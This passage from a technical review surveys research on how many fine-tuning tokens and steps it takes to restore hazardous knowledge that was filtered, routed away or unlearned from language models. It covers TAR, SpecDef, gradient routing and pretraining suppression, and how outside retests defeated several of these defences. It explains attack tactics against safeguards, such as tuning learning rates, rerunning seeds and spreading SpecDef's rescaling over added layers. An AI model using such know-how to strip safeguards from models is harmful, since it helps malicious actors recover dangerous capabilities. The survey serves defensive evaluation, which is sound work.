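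If the tokens needed for parity grow with the number of parameters, *N*, as *N*<sup>k</sup>, their share of a compute-optimal budget changes as *N*<sup>k−1</sup>, as in the earlier formula. The protein models all had the same number of pretraining tokens, so their share changes as *N*<sup>k</sup> instead. For any *k* between 0 and 1, the same token counts therefore give a share that falls with model size under compute-optimal budgets and rises under a fixed one. The protein results from 150 million to 3 billion parameters imply a *k* of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. The next table divides the measured token counts by what a compute-optimal budget would have been.

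| Parameters | Actual budget | Actual share | Compute-optimal budget | Share of that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 315 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 3 billion | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 315 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 13 billion | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 315 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 60 billion | 1.3–2.2% |

The trend reverses even though the attack is unchanged, so the two papers do not necessarily disagree about how hard it is to undo filtering in larger models.

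The recalculation is rough, because a protein model trained on less data would also be easier to restore. At 650 million parameters, the gap in loss on viral proteins grew from 0.058 after 25,000 pretraining steps to 0.147 after 150,000. Compute-optimal training would cut the 150-million-parameter model's budget about a hundredfold and the largest model's only about fivefold, so the small model's gap would probably shrink more. For the share to stop falling, the small model's relearning cost would have to drop 4 to 10 times as much as the largest model's, which could happen. Maiwald and colleagues saved copies of their larger models throughout pretraining, and attacking those copies would show how strongly the cost depends on the length of pretraining.

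The choice of pretraining budget alone cannot explain why the token counts disagree. After document filtering, Glarou and Jaggi's language models needed slightly fewer tokens as they grew, while the protein models needed at least twice as many at 3 billion parameters as at 150 million. One likely reason is that the starting gap widened with size in the protein models but was almost the same in Glarou and Jaggi's two largest models.

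### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Filtering depends on accurate labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, note that the classifier O'Brien and colleagues built catches 98% of hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A looser filter would keep more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through. Gradient routing is an alternative in which the developer trains on all the data, steers what the model learns from forget-domain text into a small set of parameters, and deletes those parameters at the end.

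In the version that Shilov and colleagues call Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), the developer reserves a few components in every layer for the forget domain. Training then depends on how a text is labelled:

- On forget-domain text, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved parameters change.
- On text that is clearly from the retain domain, the reserved parameters are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
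- On unlabelled text, the whole model makes the prediction and all the parameters can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method can work even when some labels are missing because, once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled forget-domain text also mostly changes those parameters.

Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and measured how much of it leaked into the part of the model that remains after deletion. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% had leaked. By the same measure, a filter leaks 100% of what it misses, because the model trains on that text normally. Leakage fell as models grew from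 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging for larger models, but it was measured before any attack.

For the attack, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. A weak filter removed articles classed as biology, and a strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The researchers applied RMU to a model trained on everything. They then fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the untreated model.

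| Treatment | Steps to parity | Biology tokens to parity |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Restoring the knowledge took about seven times as many steps when it was removed before or during pretraining as when it was removed afterwards with RMU. The strict filter required only 8% more steps than the weak one, even though it discarded three more subjects. SGTM required slightly more steps than the weak filter, but this may not mean the knowledge was harder to relearn, because SGTM also left the model slightly worse at general knowledge. When Shilov and colleagues stopped training the weak-filter model early, at the same level of general knowledge as the SGTM model, both took about the same number of steps to restore. They attacked only one model size, so the sevenfold advantage over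 RMU could grow or shrink in larger models.

### A fixed attack on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues applied gradient routing at seven sizes with a method called GRAM. They add a small module for each forget domain to every layer of the model, alongside a core that is always active. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

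where *E*<sub>1</sub> is the core, the other *E*<sub>i</sub> are the modules, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if a module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology, for example, switches on the virology module and always updates it, but updates the core only some of the time. Removing the module later takes away most of the model's virology. One training run therefore yields several models with different knowledge, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

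Roland and colleagues used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as domains that a developer might want to remove. They compared GRAM with data filtering and with small add-on matrices trained separately for each domain. The larger the model, the further all three methods left it behind the untreated model on the removed domains. When every text had the right label, the three methods gave similar results at most sizes. When half the labels were missing, filtering left the models with 800 million parameters about as good at the removed domains as an untreated model 85% of the way through training, a compute ratio of 0.85. With GRAM, the ratio was only 0.60.

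The attack used the same 512 passages at every model size, and it recovered a smaller share of the untreated model's ability as the models grew. At the largest sizes, it did not improve the models much on the removed domains.

Part of this trend comes from the attacker's fixed budget, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. The budget's effect is larger than its share of total pretraining suggests, because larger untreated models also saw more text from each domain. The four domains together had 1% as much text as the core data. With an even split and 20 tokens per parameter, the untreated model with 50 million parameters would have seen about 2.5 million tokens on each domain, and the one with 5 billion about 250 million. The attacker therefore supplied a fifth as much domain text as the smallest untreated model had seen, but only a five-hundredth as much as the largest.

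If an attacker can find only 512 passages, those passages restore a smaller share of the missing ability in larger models. A larger model may still know as much as a smaller one after the attack, or more, because the ratio compares each attacked model with an untreated one, and untreated models also improve with size. A test with a fixed number of passages also doesn't show how many tokens an attacker would need to match the untreated model. The results for 2 billion and 5 billion parameters come from single runs.

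GRAM's experiments cannot show whether filtering scales better than post-hoc unlearning. Roland and colleagues tested post-hoc unlearning only at 800 million parameters, so there is no trend across model sizes to compare with the one for filtering. They also tested only one post-hoc method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about forget-domain text, and their attack reversed most of its effect.

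### Why similar models have budgets hundreds of times apart

Glarou and Jaggi needed 120,000 tokens to undo a document filter in a model with 224 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues needed 85 million tokens, about 700 times as many, to undo their weak filter in a model with 254 million parameters. The small difference in model size cannot account for this gap, but the two attacks differed in several other ways.

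| | Glarou and Jaggi | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 224 million | 254 million |
| Forget-domain tokens per step | 40,960 | about 260,000 |
| Steps to undo a filter | about 3 | 325 |
| Steps to undo RMU | about 4, on a filtered model | 50, on an unfiltered model |
| Learning rate of the attack | tuned for each model | not stated |
| Text for the attack and the test | PubMed papers | Wikipedia articles on biology |
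| Same source as the pretraining text? | no | yes |

Shilov and colleagues' attack used larger batches than Glarou and Jaggi's attack on a filtered model, which accounts for a factor of about 6 in the difference in cost. The number of steps accounts for the remaining factor of about 110. A single step in Shilov and colleagues' attack used more forget-domain text than Glarou and Jaggi's entire attack, so Shilov and colleagues' experiment could not have detected a cost as low as 120,000 tokens.

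The learning rate probably explains much of that. When Glarou and Jaggi tuned theirs, rates higher or lower than the best one took longer to reach parity or never did. Shilov and colleagues don't describe tuning theirs, so their attack may have taken many more steps than necessary. The optimiser matters less. When Glarou and Jaggi used AdamW throughout, undoing the filter at 224 million parameters took 190,000 tokens, which would still leave a gap of about 450 times.

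The two attacks also had different targets. Shilov and colleagues' untreated model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, about 137 million tokens, and the test used other articles from the same source. A filtered model had already learned Wikipedia's style, so to reach parity it had to learn biology. That makes the 85 million tokens less surprising, since they equal about 60% of the biology text in the original corpus. Glarou and Jaggi's untreated model had trained on educational web pages and not on the PubMed collection, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the style of the papers.

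The RMU results help to separate these explanations. Shilov and colleagues' RMU model had already learned biology in pretraining, so the attacker had little to teach, yet restoring the knowledge still took 13 million tokens. That is 76 times as many as Glarou and Jaggi needed for a model with both a filter and RMU, and about 260 times the roughly 50,000 extra tokens they needed when RMU was added to the filter. If the way the attacks were run inflated both of Shilov and colleagues' token budgets by the same factor, it would account for most of the 700-fold gap, and the greater amount of knowledge to teach would add a factor of roughly 3 to 9. This split is rough because Glarou and Jaggi's 50,000 extra tokens amount to only about one training step.

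Neither figure is a good estimate of how much training a skilled attacker needs to relearn what a filter removed. Glarou and Jaggi's figure is probably too low for the knowledge itself, as their tests with medical questions suggested. Shilov and colleagues' figure is probably too high, because a tuned attack with smaller batches might need far fewer tokens. The hundreds of millions of tokens used for the protein models may also be too high, because Maiwald and colleagues also used large batches and did not tune the learning rate. Repeating the Wikipedia attack with Glarou and Jaggi's search for the best settings would show how many of the 85 million tokens are needed to learn biology.

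## Does training a finished model to resist fine-tuning raise the cost?

Data filtering and gradient routing have to start before pretraining, so a developer who already has a trained model cannot use them, but could instead train the model to resist fine-tuning. The published methods slow down some attacks on models with about 8 billion parameters, but outside testers have repeatedly broken them with small changes to the attack. The research behind these methods also doesn't establish whether the protection grows or shrinks with model size.

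### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

The best-known method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They start with a model that has already undergone unlearning by a method similar to RMU. They then look for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

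Here attack(θ) is the weights an attacker would get by fine-tuning the model from θ. The loss 𝓛<sub>TR</sub> is low if the attacked model is still bad at the forget domain, 𝓛<sub>retain</sub> is low if the released model is still good at everything else, and the two λs weight these losses. The problem has two levels because the attacker's training run is nested inside the developer's.

One update goes as follows:

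1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Test the copy on forget-domain text and work out which change to its weights would make its predictions less certain.
3. Throw the copy away and apply that change to the original weights, averaged over several simulated attacks.
4. In the same update, adjust the original weights to predict retain-domain text well and to keep the activations on it close to what they were before this training.

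Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times. In the third step, the attacked model has weights θ + δ, where δ is the change made by the attack and depends on θ. Tracing that dependence through 64 steps of fine-tuning would take a lot of computation, so they treat δ as fixed. TAR's updates therefore account for what to change at the end of the attacker's path, but not for how a different starting point would alter the path.

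The choice of loss in the second step also mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to have a high prediction loss after the attack, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell back. When they trained the model to be uncertain in its predictions instead, the simulated attacker eventually made little progress at any point in its run.

They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP, averaged over the attacks. The last column gives accuracy on MMLU, excluding the subjects related to each forget domain.

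| Forget domain | Untreated | RMU, before → after attack | TAR, before → after attack | Other subjects, untreated → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

In biology, the average attack recovered 86% of the accuracy that RMU had removed, but only 17% of what TAR had removed. TAR also lowered the model's accuracy in other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR was less reliable against attacks that train a small set of added weights, and against attacks that use some learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks.

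### How the claim held up in a retest

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. An earlier version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by attacking the models that Tamirisa and colleagues had published. They used only fine-tuning, the kind of attack that TAR was designed to withstand.

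The retest began with five runs of each of three original attacks, with only the random seed changed. In the original test, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised biology accuracy to about 45%. In the retest, the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for each attack, close to the untreated model's accuracy. An attacker needs only one success, so a defence that fails one time in five multiplies the expected cost by only five.

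Random variation can also change how defences rank. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares its own defence, BECON, with RepNoise, which trains a model so that its activations on harmful text look like random noise. The paper ran the same attack with three random seeds and scored the harmfulness of each resulting model, with lower scores being better. RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed between 24.6 and 27.5. A comparison using only the first seed would have ranked RepNoise above BECON.

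Qi and colleagues then replaced the original training program in the attack on TAR with a widely used one and slightly altered how the learning rate changed during the run. Both changes made the attack more reliable. In the attacks that TAR had resisted, the training curves show enormous gradients in the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. Attacks that avoided this early instability recovered most of the biology accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen their loss to avoid a defence that works only at the start of an attack, but the protection that remained seems to have worked only then.

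Training on retain-domain text also restored most of the biology accuracy. This text should not have taught the model the forgotten material, so TAR, like RMU, had left much of the knowledge in the weights.

The results also depended on the test format. The first published TAR model scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in a chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full replies, the model scored more than 45%. Tamirisa and colleagues had found biology text in the data they used to preserve other abilities, and released a second version trained without it. The chat format did not raise that version's score, but the model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% for the untreated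 model.

Qi and colleagues also objected to reporting an average over attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the earlier version of the paper, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology text, and only two used the small added weights that both teams found effective. Suppose a model scores 27% after each of 26 attacks and 65% after each of the other two. The average is below 30%, even though an attacker who picks either of those two recovers nearly all the lost knowledge.

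The revised version of the TAR paper cites this retest and claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands.

### Wider tests of resistance to fine-tuning

Developers of methods other than TAR have also reported more resistance than outside tests support. In a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), Casper and colleagues found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers support only several hundred.

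TamperBench tries to close this gap by running the same attacks on every model. Hossain and colleagues applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general exam by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing its answers were.

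They report three main findings:

- The most damaging attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the techniques of jailbreak prompts. It produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models. Its average was 0.84, though, and ordinary harmful fine-tuning was close behind at 0.82.
- Models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, did not consistently resist better or worse than their base versions. In the Qwen3 family they ended up less harmful after attack, and in the Llama 3 family more so.
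- Most of the defences failed. The most successful attack on each of the 21 models, with or without a defence, reached a score above 0.74.

TAR did slightly better than the other defences, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the general exam before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the model without TAR. Part of the drop in harmfulness may therefore come from the model giving worse answers to everything. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it reduced the average harmfulness of one from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

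The researchers also checked whether poor settings had caused the defences to fail. Tuning a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attack, but under the full attack, harmfulness still ended at 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence.

These scores reflect both whether a model answers and how good its answers are, and most of the models had never undergone unlearning. TamperBench is therefore better evidence about how easily fine-tuning removes refusals than about the cost of relearning biology.

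### What a sweep of learning rates found

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured relearning directly in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They attacked models protected by ten earlier methods, most of them unlearning methods, at up to five learning rates each. They counted the steps until a model answered 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, and stopped after about 500 steps. The table shows a selection of the results, averaged over three runs.

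| Model | Accuracy before attack | Result at the slowest learning rate | Fewest steps to 60% at any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 60% after 93 steps | 10 |
| RMU | 25.9% | stopped at 55.8% | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | stopped at 46.8% | 30 |
| NPO | 28.2% | stopped at 50.6% | 40 |
| TAR | 29.0% | stopped at 30.7% | 66 |
| O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model | 40.8% | not tested | 126 |

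TAR looks almost impossible to undo at the slowest learning rate, but it lasts 66 steps at the rate most effective for the attack, about three times as long as RMU. None of the ten methods kept the model below 60% at every learning rate. So the "thousands of steps" in some earlier claims may reflect poorly chosen attacks as much as strong defences.

The step counts include more than relearning. Even the untreated model started below 60%, so some of the steps must have taught the models how to handle the test, or shortcuts such as choosing the longest answer. That may also help to explain why the filtered model reached the threshold in 126 steps, when O'Brien and colleagues had attacked their models for up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues used stricter questions and only one learning rate.

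### Why slowing down the attacker has a limit

Rosati and colleagues argue that defences of this type have something in common. They leave the attacker's goal within reach and try to make the journey longer. The theory of optimisation describes how long it has to be. For a well-behaved loss, the best standard method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within ε of the lowest loss after

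$$T\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

steps. Here θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the starting weights, θ<sub>*</sub> for the weights the attacker is aiming at, and *L* for the largest curvature of the loss, which describes how abruptly the slope can change.

A defender could try to start the weights further from θ<sub>*</sub>, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with image classifiers, with some success. But Rosati and colleagues point out that a large pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, which leaves little distance to add. A defender could also try to surround the starting point with places where training gets stuck, but these are rare, and the randomness in ordinary training tends to move the weights out of them. The remaining option is to raise *L*.

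High curvature slows training because it forces the attacker to take small steps. For example, the loss ½(*Lx*² + *y*²) has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its curvature in the *x* direction is *L*. Gradient descent overshoots in that direction and diverges if the learning rate is above 2/*L*. With *L* = 1, a learning rate of 0.5 is safe and halves *y* at every step. With *L* = 10,000, the attacker has to use a learning rate of about 0.0001, and halving *y* takes about 6,900 steps. If *L* is large enough, the weight updates become too small for the computer's arithmetic to register.

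Rosati and colleagues' defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model does. For example, a layer that multiplies its input by 2 can be replaced with one that multiplies by 20,000 followed by one that multiplies by 0.0001, and the output stays the same. But if fine-tuning then adds 0.0001 to the second factor, the output doubles, whereas adding 0.0001 to the original factor of 2 would have changed it by only 0.005%. SpecDef does this to the strongest directions in a few layers. It needs no training and takes under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters.

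With a multiplier of 10,000, every attack on an unlearned 8-billion-parameter model, at any learning rate, ruined the model instead of recovering its biology knowledge. General abilities before the attack changed by at most about 1 point. However, SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, including the harmless fine-tuning that many people download open-weight models to do.

A smaller multiplier can even help the attacker. On the 20-billion-parameter model, a multiplier of 1,000 shortened one attack from 580 steps to 16, although at least one of the three runs damaged the model. Modern optimisers can use the larger gradients as long as training remains stable.

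An attacker who understands the defence can also undo it. If a layer stretches some direction by a factor *M*, the attacker can spread that factor over *r* layers, each of which stretches it by only

$$M^{1/r}$$

The largest factor falls very quickly as *r* grows. A factor of a billion becomes about 32,000 with two layers and 180 with four. If a defender makes *M* a thousand times larger, the attacker needs only a fixed number of extra layers, so the attacker's cost grows in proportion to the logarithm of *M*.

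Rosati and colleagues confirmed this on a 360-million-parameter model in which they had modified every layer. With a multiplier of 10 million, the attacker had to make the model about ten times as large, but each training step took only 2.8 times as long (7.5 seconds instead of 2.7). They conclude that such defences may prevent accidents and deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a well-funded group.

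The proof covers defences that use the size of the weights to slow training. It does not extend to data filtering, because rescaling layers cannot supply knowledge that a model never learned.

If the number of extra layers per original layer depends only on the multiplier, SpecDef would make an attack more expensive by the same factor at every model size, so the cost would grow with size no faster than before. Deeper models might need more extra layers, since the remaining factors multiply from one layer to the next, but Rosati and colleagues did not test this across model sizes.

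### Relearning delay and minor components

Tran and Woo, whose measure of relearning delay adds up the remaining error during an attack, also designed an unlearning method to increase it. They show that, for a convex loss and plain gradient descent, the delay satisfies

$$\text{RCD}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d}\,\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_U)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big]$$

where λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>d</sub> are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss on the forget data, and the bracket is the gap in loss between the unlearned model and one that has fully learned those data. Their method widens the gap with gradient ascent and tries to raise the ratio by repeatedly mixing random noise into the weights. Training on the retain set meanwhile preserves other abilities.

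Raising an upper bound on the delay does not necessarily raise the delay. In image classifiers attacked with plain gradient descent, the method combined a long delay with good performance on the retained images. Tran and Woo then applied it to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on top of two existing methods for removing nudity. For this test they had to use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight separately. The combination of gradient ascent and noise shortened the delay by 4% with one existing method and 5% with the other. Since most people fine-tune large models with Adam or something similar, the result under plain gradient descent is weak evidence about a real attack.

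*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* takes a different approach, based on which parts of a model's activations unlearning changes. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, the minor components. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. A simplified model of training predicts that the share of the change reversed along component *k* after *T* steps is about

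$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

where σ<sub>k</sub>² is the variance of the activations along that component and *c* is a constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one component in 10 steps, a component with a hundredth of the variance recovers only 2% in that time and needs 1,000 steps to reach 90%.

The proposed method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones. The paper tests it with Deeb and Roger's procedure, in which the attacker trains the model on some of the forgotten questions and tests it on the others. The table gives percent accuracy on WMDP biology for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% before unlearning. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that changes the output of certain layers, and CIR is an earlier technique that filters dominant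 directions out of the weight updates.

| Method | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The last combination scores close to chance after the attack and lowers MMLU by less than 1 point, far less than TAR does. But most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU alone lowers the score after relearning by only about 1 point in biology, though it has a larger effect in some other tests. Adding MCU to CIR also helped in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

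This result is promising, but it does not establish a relearning cost. A real attacker, unlike the one in Deeb and Roger's procedure, could also train on relevant papers. The theory predicts only that recovery will be slow. Rosati and colleagues did not include CIR or MCU in their sweep of learning rates, and TAR also looked strong until outsiders varied the attack.

### The missing comparison between model sizes

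The table shows where researchers have tested these methods.

| Method | Models | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| RepNoise, as retested by Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 | 7 billion |
| Seven defences applied by Hossain and colleagues, including TAR and Booster | Llama 3, Qwen3 | 8 billion |
| SpecDef | SmolLM2, Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS | 360 million, 8 billion, 20 billion |
| Tran and Woo's method | image classifiers, Stable Diffusion | no language models |
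| MCU | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Gemma 2 | 8 to 9 billion |

Only SpecDef has been tested across a wide range of model sizes, but Rosati and colleagues used different attacks and modified different numbers of layers at each size, so their results do not form a trend. LOCUS, discussed earlier, was tested against the same attack at 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to show a trend.

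TamperBench comes closest to a comparison across sizes. It includes Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 8 billion. Hossain and colleagues also ran a few attacks on larger models. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the larger models scored higher for harmfulness, with 0.86 for Qwen3-32B against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct against 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. After jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.89.

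Removing refusals was therefore no harder in larger models. But none of the models compared had a defence against fine-tuning beyond its developer's normal safety training, and the scores measure how harmful a model became, not how much training that took. A larger model may also score higher just because it writes better answers. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, follows a model throughout fine-tuning and combines the results into a single measure, which would be more informative for this purpose.

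To find out how resistance changes with size, researchers would have to apply one defence to several models from the same family, retune it for each, search for the best attack on each, and record how much fine-tuning it takes to reach a fixed threshold and to reach parity. Until someone does this, a developer cannot tell whether a defence that lasts 66 steps in a model with 8 billion parameters would last 10 steps or 1,000 in one a hundred times as large.

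The answer matters because the starting point is so low. An undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, works out how fast the cost would have to grow. It says that no published measurements of resistance against model size exist, which overlooks Rathi and Radford's work on filtering, but its reasoning does not depend on that. It assumes that the cost of an attack, *C*, follows a power law in the number of parameters, *N*:

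$$C=C_0\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

The post puts the 10,000-step attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models at about $200, four times Maiwald and colleagues' estimate. For the cost to stay above the post's threshold of $10,000 for three years, the attack would have to cost about $27,000 today if computing gets 1.4 times cheaper each year. The table gives the exponent β this would require, starting from 7 billion parameters. The second row applies the same price per step to a 300-step attack, a length consistent with outside tests of defences added after pretraining.

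| Cost at 7 billion parameters | β needed at 70 billion | β needed at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (10,000 steps) | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| $6 (300 steps) | 3.7 | 1.8 |

If an attack needs the same number of tokens at every model size, as undoing RMU roughly did in Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, β is 1, which is not enough in any of the four cases. A defence added to a finished model would have to make attacks on larger models take many more tokens, and so far no one has shown that any such defence does this.

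## Does suppressing knowledge during pretraining make the cost grow with size?

In one experiment it did. Glarou and Jaggi trained language models to get worse at medicine while they were learning everything else. Undoing this took about five times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest, whereas undoing RMU took roughly the same number at every size. Casper and colleagues had suggested that tamper-resistance algorithms might work better if run during pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi's method is a simple version of that idea. It uses gradient ascent on some of the text and, unlike TAR, doesn't simulate attacks.

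### One step backwards for every fifty forwards

The method, which they call DETER, starts from the document filter described earlier, which removes the most medical fifth of the corpus. Normally the removed documents play no further part in training, but here some of them serve as negative examples:

1. Take the highest-scoring medical documents, enough to make up 5% of the corpus.
2. Pretrain as usual on the filtered corpus.
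3. After every 50 steps, take one gradient-ascent step on a batch of the medical documents.
4. Continue ordinary pretraining from the new weights, and repeat until training ends.

The cutoff in the first step is strict because any harmless document in the set would train the model against harmless knowledge. In a test on labelled pages, 94% of the documents above the cutoff were medical, but about half of all the medical documents fell below it.

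If θ<sub>t</sub> stands for the weights after *t* steps of pretraining, the suppression step is

$$\theta_t'=\text{Update}\big(\theta_t,\ \nabla\mathcal{L}_F(\theta_t);\ c\,\eta_t\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_F=-\,\ell_{\text{medical}}$$

Here ℓ<sub>medical</sub> is the usual prediction loss on the medical batch, so lowering its negative makes the predictions worse. Update is one step of the optimiser, and η<sub>t</sub> is the ordinary pretraining learning rate at that moment. The suppression strength *c* multiplies that rate. At *c* = 5, each suppression update on medical text uses five times the ordinary learning rate, but these updates happen only once every 50 steps.

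Optimisers decide each step using a record of past gradients, such as a running average, as well as the new gradient. Glarou and Jaggi keep one record for pretraining and another for suppression, so the two kinds of training affect each other only through the weights. Suppression adds about 2% to the computation, and the second record takes a third to a half more memory.

### The trend in tokens, computation and pretraining share

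The table gives the cost of bringing the suppressed models to parity on PubMed papers.

| Cost of reaching parity | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 390,000 | 470,000 | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |
| Multiple of the cost after filtering alone | 3 | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| Steps | 10 | 11 | 39 | 51 |
| Pretraining share | 0.017% | 0.010% | 0.015% | 0.010% |
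| Operations | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ | 4.9 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed for relearning rises fivefold and the computation about fiftyfold, while that computation as a share of pretraining falls by about 40%. A power law through the two end points gives *k* ≈ 0.76, compared with about −0.06 for RMU. The difference between 10 steps and 51 is too large to be due to rounding.

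The growth is uneven, however. The token count more than triples between 224 million and 521 million parameters, but rises by only a fifth below that range and a third above it. Each size had only one pretraining run, so the jump could reflect either a real change in how larger models respond or chance variation between runs.

The four models also differ in suppression strength and in the number of suppression steps. The largest had a strength of 3 instead of 5, to keep its general performance in line with the others. Weaker suppression should make a model easier to attack, so this probably doesn't explain the rise. Part of the apparent effect of size could, however, come from the number of suppression steps. Larger models train for longer, so at one suppression step in every 50 training steps, the smallest model received about 140 and the largest about 1,260. One test at 113 million parameters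 counts against this explanation, because the attack took slightly fewer tokens after two and a half times as many suppression steps, though each step was weaker. Giving every size the same number of steps would separate the two effects.

Attacking the largest model would still take only about half a minute and cost less than three cents on the rented chip in the earlier example. The attacker would need about 20 novels' worth of medical text, whereas one novel's worth was enough after filtering alone.

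### What happens to biology

Suppression should ideally reduce a model's knowledge of medicine and leave its other knowledge intact, including biology. The next table shows how much higher the loss on correct exam answers was with suppression than in the unfiltered model, before any attack.

| Subject and treatment | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
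| Medicine, suppression | 3.94 | 4.19 | 4.79 | 4.09 |
| Biology, suppression | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Biology, filtering alone | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Other subjects, suppression | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

At the largest size, the suppressed model typically gave each token of a correct biology answer 55% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, compared with 64% after filtering alone. For medical answers the figure was less than 2%. The extra harm that suppression did to biology answers shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 as models grew, although the weaker setting probably accounts for part of the final drop. Loss on ordinary retained web text stayed within 0.04 of the unfiltered model's at every size.

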